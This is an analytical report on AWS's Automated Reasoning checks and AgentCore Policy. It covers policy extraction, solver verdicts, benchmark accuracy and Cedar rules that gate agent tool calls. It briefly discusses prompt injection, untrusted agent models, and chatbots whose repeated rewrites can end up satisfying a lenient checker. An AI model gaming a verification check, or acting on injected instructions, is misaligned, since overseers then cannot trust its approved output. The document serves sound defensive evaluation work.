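`(=> (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 12)) eligible)`

The arrow means "if ... then", so anyone who is full-time and has at least 12 months of service is eligible. A rule without an "if" holds in every case. This works for facts such as "tenure can't be negative", but the extraction sometimes produces a rule without the condition that was in the handbook. If the policy contained just `eligible`, everyone would be eligible, and an employee's statement that they weren't eligible would contradict the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* calls this the most damaging common mistake. It also warns that no rule takes priority over another, because in logic they all apply at once. If employees on probation are an exception, the leave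 rule has to exclude them.

AWS suggests using a language model to rewrite long or wordy documents as if-then statements before uploading them. Someone has to compare the result with the original, because the model may invent rules or drop exceptions.

Two automatic reports help people review the policy once it exists. The quality report lists structural faults, such as rules that conflict or variables that no rule uses. The fidelity report links each rule and variable to the statements in the document that support it, so an HR manager who has never seen SMT-LIB can check the policy against familiar text. The fidelity report also gives the policy two scores between 0 and 1, for how much of the document it covers and how accurately. AWS added the references to the source document in February 2026 (*Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026).

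### Testing and repairing the rules

AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends two kinds of test. The customer starts with scenarios, which are combinations of values that the rules permit. The system generates them and shows the most suspicious first, and the customer judges whether each could really happen. Scenarios don't involve translation from English, so a strange one points to a fault in the rules. The customer then runs sample questions and answers, each with the verdict they expect. These also test the translation.

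Since November 2025, the system has been able to write the sample questions itself, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced. This saves work, but the questions come from the same document as the rules. If the system misreads a clause when writing both the rule and the question, the test will pass even though the rule is wrong.

The repair tools from June 2026 start from a failed test. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a leave policy that passes three of its four tests. In the fourth, the chatbot tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that they qualify for leave. The customer expected the check to reject this answer, but the check approved it because the only relevant rule grants leave after six months without excluding part-time staff. The customer supplies the handbook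 and an instruction to exclude part-time staff. The system then drafts a change, simulates its effect on the saved tests and adjusts it until they pass, which typically takes one to a few minutes. A second tool rewrites variable descriptions that language models interpret in different ways.

Neither tool changes the policy until a person accepts the proposal. According to AWS, the customer can accept with confidence if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. Four passing tests don't justify that confidence, because they cover very few of the questions employees might ask. AWS also recommends a new fidelity report after each repair, because a fall in the accuracy score may mean that the rules have drifted from the handbook. The report helps, but its score doesn't prove that the rules match the handbook either.

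### Translating the question and answer

Once the chatbot is in service, an employee tells it that they are full-time and have been with the company for 18 months, and asks if they can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. Several language models independently translate the exchange into an if-then statement. The "if" part contains the *premises*, here `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the "then" part contains the *claims*, here `eligible = true`.

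Premises usually come from the question, but they can also come from the answer. If the chatbot had written "yes, as long as you have worked here for at least a year", that condition would be a premise. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains that the models classify statements as premises or claims during translation.

The system then checks whether the translations have the same logical meaning, even if they look different. For example, "at least 12" and "not less than 12" agree. The share of models that agree becomes a confidence score, and the customer sets the threshold it must meet. Suppose two of three models translate "2 years" as 24 months and the third translates it as 2. The majority translation scores 0.67, which would pass a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.9 the system would report an ambiguous translation.

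Agreement is useful evidence, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. If a vague description leads all three models to mistranslate "2 years" as 2, the confidence score is still 1.0.

### Seven possible verdicts

Once it has a translation, the system passes it to an SMT solver. Write *R* for the rules, *P* for the premises and *C* for the claims. Two questions settle the verdict. Can the rules, the premises and the claims all be true together? And can the rules and premises be true while the claims are false? AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyGeneratedTestCase*, a page for programmers, defines the four main verdicts in words, which amount to this:

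| Verdict | *R* ∧ *P* ∧ *C* | *R* ∧ *P* ∧ ¬*C* | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | Possible | Impossible | The claims follow from the rules and premises |
| INVALID | Impossible | Possible | The claims contradict the rules and premises |
| SATISFIABLE | Possible | Possible | The claims may be true or false, depending on something unstated |
| IMPOSSIBLE | Impossible | Impossible | The rules and premises already contradict each other |

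Contradictory statements need their own verdict, IMPOSSIBLE, because anything can be proved from them. If an employee claims to be both full-time and part-time, the solver could prove both that they are eligible for leave and that they aren't. A contradiction in the policy has the same effect. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example in which one rule makes all full-time employees eligible for leave and another excludes anyone with six months of service or less. A full-time employee with three months of service is then both eligible and ineligible.

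The other three verdicts mean that the solver has reached no conclusion:

- TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS means that too few models agreed. The system returns up to two competing interpretations and an example of how they differ.
- TOO_COMPLEX means that the text or the policy exceeded the processing limits.
- NO_TRANSLATIONS means that some or all of the text didn't match any variable in the policy.

An answer may contain several claims, each with its own verdict. AWS advises taking the worst verdict as the overall result. From worst to best, the verdicts are ambiguous translation, IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE and VALID.

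In the preview, the checks could return "Valid" even if an answer was true only under unstated assumptions, which they listed. The current version returns SATISFIABLE for such an answer.

### One rule and three answers

Suppose the company intends the leave rule to be complete, so that employees are eligible if and only if they are full-time and have at least 12 months of service. Write *F* for "full-time", *m* for months of service and *E* for "eligible":

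$$E \leftrightarrow (F \land m \geq 12)$$

In the first test, an employee says that they are full-time and have worked for 8 months, and the chatbot tells them they are eligible. The solver looks for a way to make everything true:

$$(E \leftrightarrow (F \land m \geq 12)) \;\land\; F \;\land\; m = 8 \;\land\; E$$

If *E* is true, the rule requires *m* to be at least 12, but *m* is 8, so there is no solution. If the solver replaces *E* with ¬*E*, it finds a solution, a full-time employee who doesn't qualify yet. The answer is therefore INVALID, and the application receives the rule that the answer broke.

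In the second test the employee has worked for 14 months. The solver now tries to make the claim false:

$$(E \leftrightarrow (F \land m \geq 12)) \;\land\; F \;\land\; m = 14 \;\land\; \lnot E$$

The employee meets both conditions, so the rule makes *E* true, which contradicts ¬*E*. The claim can't be false, but it can be true, so the answer is VALID.

The third employee says they are full-time but not how long they have worked there, and the chatbot again tells them they are eligible. This is true if *m* = 12 but false if *m* = 3, so the verdict is SATISFIABLE, and the system returns one scenario for each case. By comparing the scenarios, the application can determine that it should ask for the employee's length of service. It could also have the chatbot add the missing condition. "You are eligible if you have worked here for at least 12 months" would be VALID, because the condition would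 become a premise.

Now suppose that the extraction had produced only half of the rule:

$$(F \land m \geq 12) \rightarrow E$$

This is a reasonable translation of the handbook. "Full-time employees with at least 12 months of service are eligible" doesn't literally exclude anyone else, although most readers would assume that it does. The weaker rule changes the results as follows:

| Situation and answer | "If and only if" | "If" |
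|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 8 months, "you are eligible" | INVALID | SATISFIABLE |
| Full-time, 14 months, "you are eligible" | VALID | VALID |
| Full-time, "you are eligible" | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |
| Full-time, 8 months, "you are not eligible" | VALID | SATISFIABLE |

The false answer in the first row is no longer INVALID. Eight months of service doesn't meet the weaker rule's condition, so the rule allows *E* to be true or false. No premises could make "you are eligible" contradict this rule, because setting *E* to true always satisfies it. For the same reason, the solver can never prove that someone is *not* eligible, so it can no longer prove the correct answer in the last row.

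A SATISFIABLE result still signals that something may be missing. But one of AWS's suggested responses is to show the user the answer with a caveat that it may be incomplete, and this employee would then get a false answer. Asking the employee for more information wouldn't help, since they have already given both facts that matter. The two scenarios would differ only in whether the employee is eligible, so a careful developer might realise that the policy lacks a rule.

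AWS recommends the one-way "if" as the most important pattern for writing rules, and its documentation uses a one-way leave rule throughout. It also explains how to find the gap. One of its sample scenarios is a full-time employee with 3 months of service who is eligible, and a customer who rejects that scenario has discovered that a rule is missing. The troubleshooting guide suggests an additional rule for such cases:

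`(=> (and isFullTime (<= tenureMonths 12)) (not eligibleForParentalLeave))`

This catches the false answer about 8 months, but it applies only to full-time employees, so a claim that a part-time employee is eligible still can't be rejected. It also excludes an employee with exactly 12 months of service. If the handbook requires at least 12 months, that employee qualifies, but the solver would prove that they don't. Elsewhere in the guide, a requirement of "12+ months" becomes "more than 12" in a one-way rule, which leaves the same employee's eligibility undetermined.

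The guide's fix for the contradictory rules about leave after six months has a similar gap. It merges them into one rule that makes full-time employees with more than six months of service eligible. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the rule that excluded newer staff. The result for a claim that someone with three months of service is eligible then changes from IMPOSSIBLE to SATISFIABLE, when it should be INVALID.

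### Which steps are proofs

| Step | Who or what carries it out | Is it a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the document into rules | Language models, then a person who reviews the result | No |
| Test and repair the rules | People, with automatic suggestions | No |
| Translate the question and answer | Several language models | No |
| Compare the claims with the rules | An SMT solver | Yes |
| Decide what to do with the verdict | The customer's application | No |

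AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors. When a test gives a surprising result, AWS advises customers to look at the translation first.

A mistranslation can lead to a wrong verdict even when the proof is correct. Suppose a full-time employee with 2 years of service asks about leave, and the models translate the 2 years as 2 months. Under the "if and only if" rule, the checks would mark the correct answer, "you are eligible", as INVALID, but would mark "you are not eligible" as VALID and give the application the rules that prove it.

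Other researchers have made the same criticism of this kind of system. *FOL-Proof* (2026) argues that pairing a language model with a solver only moves reasoning errors to autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into logic. It proposes checking the model's translation against formulas from a second translator that follows fixed rules. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which mentions AWS's product as a deployed example, calls the resulting guarantee "powerful but conditional". It points out that two translations with different meanings can lead to the same verdict, so the verdict alone can't show which is faithful to the text. AWS's comparison of several translations reduces this risk, but all of its translators are language models and may share weaknesses.

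Even so, separating translation from solving has advantages. The hardest part of applying a complicated policy is often working out how its conditions interact, which a solver does better than a person or a language model. The system also records the translation and the rules behind each verdict, so an auditor who finds a mistake can see whether the translation or a rule caused it. This is rarely possible when one language model grades another.

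### What the checks leave to the customer

The checks report problems but never block an answer, so the customer's application must handle them. By contrast, Greenlight, a newer AWS service, blocks an AI agent's forbidden actions, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. When an answer is INVALID, AWS recommends sending the chatbot the rules the answer broke and asking for a new version, which is then checked again. If several attempts fail, the application should show a standard message instead.

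This loop can fix many mistakes, but it also gives a wrong answer several chances to pass. Suppose mistranslations let 1% of wrong answers pass. If the chatbot writes five wrong versions and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 5%.

A simple setup mistake can prevent the checks from running. Two of the three ways to call them require the developer to tag the text to be checked. If the tags are missing, the request still succeeds without an error message, but the answer is not checked. The only sign is a counter in the response that reads zero.

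A VALID verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the check may find the statement valid. The system will probably list the fake note as untranslated, and AWS tells customers to treat such text as a warning. But in AWS's sample code for choosing the overall result, NO_TRANSLATIONS ranks as less serious than VALID, so an answer with one proved claim and one untranslatable claim counts as valid unless the developer adds another check.

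The documentation lists several other limits:

- The checks offer no protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in its input. They evaluate whatever text they receive.
- They ignore material unrelated to the policy, so they can't tell whether an answer is off topic.
- If part of the text is encoded or disguised, they may skip all of it.
- They support only US English.
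- They need the complete answer, so they don't work with streaming, in which a chatbot displays its words as it produces them. They also add a delay, which grows with the number of variables.
- Exponents and irrational numbers can make a problem too complex for the solver.

Source documents are limited to 5 MB and 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 English words. At the general release, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gave a much higher limit of 122,880 tokens, or up to about 100 pages. Customers can split a longer document and add it to the policy in parts. AWS recommends building policies in parts even from shorter documents, because ten well-tested rules are more useful than a hundred untested ones.

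### What the proof covers, who specified it and what it assumes

Each proof covers one exchange between a user and a chatbot, after the exchange has been translated into logic. It does not prove anything about the model that wrote the answer or about that model's next answer. The solver's step alone would reach level 9 on the 2024 proposal's verifier scale, but the full process from English to verdict would not, because there is no sound bound on the chance of a mistranslation.

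The customer is responsible for the specification, although AWS's language models write the first draft. On the 2024 scale, it comes closest to level 4, which uses logic at the top and neural networks to interpret some of the concepts, because language models decide whether an employee's words amount to "full-time". The specification covers far less than safety in general. If a company's leave policy is unfair or even illegal, the product will still mark answers that faithfully repeat it as VALID.

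The proof also assumes that the premises are true. If an employee claims 14 months of service but has worked for only 8, the answer "you are eligible" is still VALID unless the application looks up the real figure. The policy doesn't model what happens after someone acts on the answer, such as whether a borrower who qualifies for a mortgage will be able to repay it. AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) tells banks and insurers that automated reasoning can't predict future events and isn't suitable for decisions that require human judgement.

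## How accurate Automated Reasoning checks are

When AWS released the checks to all customers in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The announcement doesn't mention a test or formula behind the figure, which AWS was still using in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In AWS's own published test, the checks recognised about 15 of every 100 correct answers, though many readers would take the advertised figure to mean that they recognise 99.

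The 99% figure probably comes from the same research, in which Bayless and colleagues report that the checks exceed 99% on a measure they call soundness. The first version of their paper appeared in November 2025. A revised version uses a slightly larger test and compares the checks with newer models.

### What the 99% measures

Bayless and colleagues turn the logical idea of soundness into a rate:

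$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all answers checked}}$$

A wrong approval is a VALID verdict on an answer that isn't valid. The denominator includes every answer, even those the checker did not approve, so a checker can raise its soundness by approving fewer answers. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Bayless and colleagues acknowledge this and also report *recall*, the share of valid answers that the checker marks VALID.

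The November 2025 version described soundness in words as the probability that content classified as valid is valid. That is a different measure, *precision*, which counts only the approved answers. The revised version keeps the formula and explains the choice. AWS's customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. An employee who has just read an approved answer about parental leave would care more about precision.

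The test uses ConditionalQA, an existing set of questions about policy documents, in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. The team took 391 questions about 59 documents and made faulty answers by altering good ones, for example by deleting a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no. This gave 377 valid answers and 186 others, including answers to 14 questions that the documents don't settle. The team checked each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions in all. Language models wrote the rules, which nobody corrected.

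| | Marked VALID | Not marked VALID | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

The ten wrong approvals among 1,689 decisions give a soundness of 99.4%. Precision is 169 out of 179, or 94.4%, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. Recall is 169 out of 1,131, or 14.9%. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, is about 42%.

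The 99.4% soundness figure is hard to judge without a baseline, and on its own it makes the checks look almost perfect. A checker that approved 179 of these answers at random would wrongly approve about 59 and still have a soundness of 96.5%. The checks wrongly approved only 10, which is far better, but the gap between 96.5% and 99.4% makes the improvement look small.

### An example with 1,000 answers

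Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The checker approves 150 of the 900 correct answers and 2 of the 100 wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but the rates are close to the measured ones.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − 2/1,000 | 99.8% |
| Precision | 150/152 | 98.7% |
| Recall | 150/900 | 16.7% |

The checker is almost never wrong when it returns "valid", but it leaves 750 good answers unconfirmed. An unconfirmed answer is only slightly more likely to be wrong than an unchecked one. Of the 848 unconfirmed answers, 98 are wrong, or 11.6%, compared with 10% before any checking. A company that had its staff review only those 848 would save them about 15% of the work. Blocking all 848 would stop the 98 bad answers but also discard the 750 good ones.

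Precision is higher here than in AWS's test mainly because fewer of the answers were wrong to begin with, so a customer's results will depend on how often its chatbot already answers correctly.

The benchmark scores also group together every verdict other than VALID, so they don't show how often an INVALID verdict is right. This gap is significant because AWS also sells the product as a way to detect false answers.

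### How other checkers compare

Bayless and colleagues ran the same test on several other methods. In the simplest, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether an answer is correct according to the document. SelfCheckGPT compares several responses from a model for consistency. LINC, like AWS's checks, translates text into logic and uses a prover.

| Method | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Wrong approvals |
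|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's checks, three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
| AWS's checks, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 14 |
| AWS's checks, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 27 |
| Three model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 30 |
| One model judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 49 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 118 |
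| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 1 |

Only AWS's checks and LINC reached the 99% target. LINC failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases, so AWS's product is more useful.

The checks made fewer wrong approvals than three unanimous model judges mostly because they approved fewer answers. The judges made three times as many wrong approvals, but they also approved more than twice as many answers. Of the checks' 179 approvals, ten were wrong; at the judges' error rate, about 14 would have been. A single judge with extended thinking confirmed 622 valid answers, compared with 169 for the checks, and its precision was less than two percentage points lower.

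Better models have also reduced the judges' wrong approvals. In the November 2025 version, a single judge using Claude Sonnet 3.7 made 81 wrong approvals in 1,566 decisions. The newer judge made 35 in 1,689, although it approved a smaller share of the valid answers. Wrong approvals by AWS's checks fell from 13 to 10. Bayless and colleagues expect newer models to improve the checks too, because language models do the translating, but the checks' low recall did not improve between the two versions.

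The solver has a clearer advantage when a policy's conditions interact. In one of the paper's examples, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount. Visitors may pay up to half the fee with credits, which they buy for 60 cents and spend as a dollar, in blocks of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

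Without credits, the chatbot is right. The low-season price is $37.50, the discount lowers it to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both did this calculation, assumed that the smaller discount would make credits a bad deal, and judged the answer valid. But the smaller discount, 25%, lowers the price to $28.125, or $38.125 with the processing fee. The visitor can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. That comes to $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which is six cents less than the visitor has.

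The checks returned SATISFIABLE and gave one scenario with credits and one without. A model might find the same trick if told to look harder, but the solver searches every combination the rules allow, so it can't miss one. The result still depends on a correct translation of the park's rules.

### What agreement between translations achieves

By default, the checks in the paper approve an answer only if three language models translate it the same way. Requiring this agreement, rather than using a single translation, eliminated 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. Precision rose from 92.2% to 94.4%, but recall fell by almost half.

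In the first version of the test, precision instead fell with more translations. The share of approvals that were wrong was 6.2% (22 of 354) with one translation and 7.4% (13 of 176) with three. Soundness still rose, because the checks approved only half as many answers. The differences in precision are small enough to be chance, and together the two tests provide only weak evidence that agreement makes an individual VALID verdict more reliable. The extra translations also add to the delay, which Bayless and colleagues report averages 5 to 15 seconds for each question and answer.

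Besides mistakes that all three translators share, agreement misses faulty rules, because all three translate the answer into the vocabulary of the same policy.

### What human review adds

The benchmark tested rules as the language models wrote them, although AWS tells customers to review the rules. In a small case study, Bayless and colleagues compared an unedited translation of Ryanair's refund policy with one that people had corrected, using 62 test cases, 44 of them valid.

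| | Valid answers approved | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rules | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| Corrected rules | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 | 100% | 45.5% |

Many of the problems came from the document itself. An opening statement says that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated can't get a refund, but the document later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The models translated both passages into rules without connecting them. When a test answer said that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the checks returned IMPOSSIBLE and identified the two conflicting rules, so a reviewer could see what to repair.

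Other gaps needed the airline to decide what it meant, which no translator can do for it. For example, the policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one.

Human review improved both figures at once, which stricter agreement between translations didn't do. The evidence is thin, though, because the reviewers had already run some of the tests while correcting the rules, and only about a third of the tests were new. Finding no wrong approvals in 62 cases is also compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. The work took several person-hours for one airline's policy, and a larger document needs much more. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, which few experts could review carefully.

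### Giving the chatbot another try

Low recall matters less if the chatbot can fix its answers. Bayless and colleagues tested this on human-reviewed policies from six businesses by letting a language model rewrite each unapproved answer using the checks' feedback. After three rounds, the share of VALID answers rose from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from SATISFIABLE answers, where the model could add the missing condition.

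Within five rounds of rewriting, the model turned 83% of the answers first judged INVALID and 69% of those judged SATISFIABLE into VALID ones, but only 25% of those with an ambiguous translation and none of those judged IMPOSSIBLE. In the last two groups, the problem is often in the policy, and then rewriting the answer doesn't help.

The checks determined which rewritten answers were valid, so a rise in approvals could partly mean that the model had learned to satisfy them. The 14 questions that the documents can't answer provide a better test, since no answer to them should be approved. After up to ten rewrites, AWS's checks had approved an answer to one of them, three model judges in unanimous agreement had approved answers to nine, and a single judge had approved answers to all 14. This is the paper's best evidence for using a strict checker, because a chatbot with ten attempts will usually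 find an answer that a lenient judge accepts.

### Checking the reasoning, or guiding it

AWS researchers have applied the same combination of translation and solver to a model's reasoning as well as its answers. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that translates each step of a written argument into logic. Feng was an AWS intern from the University of Pennsylvania, and the other authors worked at AWS.

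Suppose a model generates the argument that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023 and therefore qualifies for a benefit. The solver can't derive his age from his year of birth alone, so a language model supplies the missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth. It then finds the benefit rule in the source document. If every step follows from the premises, the argument passes, and a reader can see which premises it depends on.

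The team tried this on arguments by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three areas:

| | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing was a strong sign that an answer was correct for the puzzles, whose sentences are already close to logic. It was a much weaker sign for the biomedical questions, where it raised the share of correct answers by only three points. A separate model judge also found that the source text didn't support about one in eight of the biomedical premises drawn from it. Feng and colleagues state that the method proves the translated argument follows from the premises, but can't guarantee that the original argument or the premises are correct.

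*VERAFI* (2025), a study of AI agents in finance, has language models translate financial requirements into SMT-LIB, as AWS's product does. It then puts the rules and their English versions into the agent's instructions instead of using them to check its answers afterwards. This may help the agent reason, but no solver confirms that the agent obeyed the rules.

Bayless and colleagues ran a similar test on their three model judges. Giving the judges the logical rules instead of the document raised their soundness from 98.3% to 98.9% and lowered their recall from 29.0% to 24.7%. Giving them both lowered soundness to 97.6% and raised recall to 34.2%. The rules alone made the judges more cautious, an effect similar to the solver's, so a good part of the product's caution may come from the rules.

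### Where the remaining errors come from

The main objection to the product is that the solver's guarantee covers only the logic. If the solver is sound, all ten wrong approvals in AWS's test came from a faulty rule, a mistranslated answer or a wrong label in the test. The product has to estimate whether its translations are right. AWS's original announcement of the preview told customers that automated reasoning tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy", which is true of the solver but not of the translation step.

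The quality of translations is hard to measure directly because many sentences are ambiguous. *FOL-Proof* cites audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate logical reading. For example, "Every student read a book" may or may not mean that they all read the same one. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates requirements into a logic for describing sequences of events, discarded 48% of the data in existing test sets because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

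*Beyond Solver Verdicts*, by researchers at Case Western Reserve University and AWS, treats a translation as faithful if it is logically equivalent to a reference translation. The team trained a language model to detect unfaithful translations because a solver's verdict can't reveal them. During training, a solver compared thousands of translations with their references and labelled each one. The model then judged new translations without a reference.

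Each method's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen faithful translation above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing would score 0.5. On 950 translations, the trained model scored 0.961 and agreement between five translations scored 0.863. Agreement is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, but it misses errors that the trained model can find.

The same study tested round-trip translation, the approach of Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026). Round-trip methods translate the logic back into English and compare the result with the original. On a smaller set, this scored 0.578, while the trained model scored 0.950. One reason round trips can fail, according to FOL-Proof, is that the return translation can preserve a mistake from the first one. However, the low score comes from a study promoting a rival method, and the study's strict standard of equivalence suits that method.

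The trained model's score fell to 0.642 on one unfamiliar style of logic problem. When the team replaced the reference translations with a language-model panel's majority reading of the text, the trained model scored 0.679, below an ordinary model judge's 0.778. The trained model also added little to a complete question-answering system. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 76.8%, but 9.3 of those 11.3 points came from generating five translations and taking a vote.

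### Translations that err on the safe side

Another approach from AWS is to accept a translation that is strict enough, rather than look for the one correct translation. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) argue that a rule is safe to enforce if it allows only what its author would allow, even if it also forbids some harmless things.

They start with several candidate translations and use a solver to arrange them from strict to lenient. One of their examples is the requirement that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A strict candidate demands a certificate from both sides of the connection and a signed token that authorises payments. A more lenient one demands only the certificates. Call the strict rule *u*, the lenient rule *v* and the original requirement *s*. Before moving from *u* to *v*, the method asks a language model whether this holds:

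$$(v \land \lnot u) \land \text{context} \;\Rightarrow\; s$$

The part in brackets describes the extra requests the lenient rule would let in, which have certificates but no token. If the service handles card payments under a standard that requires proof of payment-specific authorisation, these requests don't meet the requirement, so the method should keep the strict rule. A language model that wrongly answers "no" leaves the rule stricter than necessary, so only a wrong "yes" can make it unsafe.

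Experts judged the results for 20 security requirements from AWS. The method chose a safe rule every time, while a majority vote among translations chose an unsafe one in five cases. The same language model without the ordering also chose an unsafe rule in five cases and rejected every candidate in six more. This suggests that narrow questions about the difference between two rules are easier to answer reliably than general questions about whether a rule is right.

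Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the method is safe if the language model answers "yes" only when it should. That is a big assumption, and it didn't always hold. Among 152 further requirements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged. The result is still relevant to AWS's product, because majority voting closely resembles the product's confidence score. The comparison is inexact because the product's default in the Bayless paper is to require unanimity, which is stricter.

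FOL-Proof relies least on language models for the check, because its second translator is rule-based and uses a hand-built grammar of English. The method abstains when it can't determine whether a model's translation is faithful. Every answer it gave on the reasoning problems was correct. But its logic has no arithmetic, so it couldn't handle a leave policy that counts months of service, and its benchmarks use much simpler English than most staff handbooks.

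### How far AWS's safeguards answer the objection

AWS doesn't deny that translation is the weak point. Its safeguards reduce translation errors by different amounts. One safeguard requires translations to be unanimous and reports the rest as ambiguous. This prevents wrong approvals, mostly by approving fewer answers. Human review can also correct faulty rules and raise recall. Customers' tests can reveal errors in the rules and the translation, but only in the cases they cover.

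Together, these safeguards make a strong case for the product as a cautious filter that clearly records its reasons. But neither the safeguards nor AWS's test shows how often the filter will be wrong on a customer's own documents. Bayless and colleagues note that altering good answers by rule, as the test does, may not reproduce the mistakes chatbots make. The altered test set is also not public, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

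### Whether a measured rate is a guarantee

Guaranteed-safe AI requires a quantitative guarantee. The 99.4% figure is the result of one test, not a guarantee. That puts it at level 2 on the 2024 proposal's scale for verifiers, far below level 9, which requires a sound bound on the probability of failure.

The soundness estimate is less exact than it looks. If all 1,689 decisions were independent, ten wrong approvals would be compatible with a soundness as low as 98.9%, at 95% confidence. But the team ran the same 563 answers three times, so the decisions aren't independent and the uncertainty is larger.

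A customer could get a better estimate of soundness from its own data. If experts checked 3,000 typical answers and found no wrong approvals, the customer could be 95% confident that soundness was at least 99.9% for answers like those. This statistical bound would be quite useful to a bank or an airline, but it would hold only while the chatbot, the policy and the users' questions stayed much the same. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same limit for testing in general. A worse chatbot would lower the figure even if the checks worked as before. In AWS's test, the checks approved 1.8% of the faulty answers, so if every answer were faulty, soundness would fall to 98.2%. A user who searched for wording that the translators get wrong could lower it further.

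To obtain a sound bound for the whole product, AWS would need a mathematical account of which questions people might ask and what their words mean. Nobody has such an account of ordinary English, which is why AWS uses language models to translate it.

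## Enforcing rules on AI agents with AgentCore Policy and Greenlight

An AI agent that gets a refund policy wrong can pay out money, not just misinform the customer as a chatbot would. Agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other software with named fields and values. A refund call might contain the tool's name, an order number and an amount of 300. Tool calls are much easier to check than a chatbot's answers because their fixed format lets a program compare them with a rule directly, without a language model translating them first.

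AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* treats the language model inside an agent as untrusted, because it may output fabricated information or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. The model only produces text, which has no effect on the world until an ordinary program carries out the model's tool calls. AWS enforces the rules at that point, outside the agent.

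AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its Policy feature checks tool calls against rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) introduced the feature on 2 December 2025, and it has since left preview. Greenlight, which AWS announced a year later, drafts the rules and analyses what an agent could do under them over many steps.

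### A refund at the gateway

Companies write the gateway's rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorization (deciding who may do what). A Cedar rule either permits or forbids a type of request. As with AWS's own access policies, a request goes through only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, regardless of the order of the rules.

AWS gives an example with two refund rules, slightly shortened here:

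```
permit (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
       < context.system.now };
```

The `principal` is whoever makes the request, and `context.input` holds the values in the tool call. Suppose a customer wants a $300 refund for an order placed 20 days ago. The language model writes a `ProcessRefund` call with the amount and the order date, and the call reaches the gateway before it reaches the refund system. The permit rule matches because 300 is less than 500. The forbid rule matches only if more than 90 days have passed since the order, so it doesn't apply, and the gateway lets the call through.

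| Tool call | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $300, order 20 days old | Matches | No match | Allow |
| Refund $300, order 120 days old | Matches | Matches | Deny |
| Refund $800, order 20 days old | No match | No match | Deny |
| Delete the customer's account | No match | No match | Deny |

No rule mentions deleting accounts, but the gateway denies the last call because it blocks everything that no rule permits. It also omits tools that the agent would never be allowed to use from the list it shows the agent.

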